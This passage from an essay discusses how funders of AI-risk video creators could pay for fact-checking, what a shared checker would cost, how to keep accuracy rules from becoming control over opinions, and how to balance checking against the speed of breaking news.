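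Opponents of AI regulation might collect some of the $200 payments for reporting errors. That would be embarrassing, but the funder would hear about the errors from them directly instead of reading about them in a hostile article.

### Cost, opinion and speed

Creators working alone can't spend 450 hours on a video or keep an adviser on call, but a funder can share one fact-checker among many of them. If the 14 fellows in Frame's second cohort each published three pieces a week, a full-time checker would have 57 minutes for each piece. At $50 an hour, that would cost $20,000 over ten weeks. Giving every piece a four-hour check would cost $84,000. Most clips don't need that long, so the checker could spend 20 minutes on each of them and several hours on a video about a new paper.

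A more serious objection is that funders could use accuracy rules to control opinions. A group that wants superintelligent AI banned might find fault with every creator who prefers a milder law, while overlooking exaggerations that help its cause. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback gives its funders no editorial influence and publicly names every source that has provided at least 1% of its yearly revenue (*Partners, Funders & Donors*). An AI risk funder could similarly pay an outside auditor for a fixed term, publish all the auditor's findings, and give up the power to cancel the contract over a finding it disliked.

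The rules should cover only errors that an auditor can check against a source, such as a wrong probability or a missing condition, and not judgements. A creator who fears a penalty may then avoid one by replacing precise claims with vague alarm. An auditor could discourage this by reporting how many checkable claims each video makes as well as how many are wrong, so that a funder can see when a channel has stopped making any.

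Checking also slows creators down. A video that took nine weeks would have missed the debate over Coxon's resignation. AI in Context's team thinks averaging more than three months per video would be too slow, because AI may advance quickly. For breaking news, a funder could accept a shorter check that confirms who said what, when, and with which conditions, and leave the technical claims for a later video. A creator using an interview clip could at least watch the few minutes before and after it. The delay would still lose some views when an algorithm favours whoever posts first, but a creator paid by the week, like Trazzi, wouldn't lose wages by waiting.
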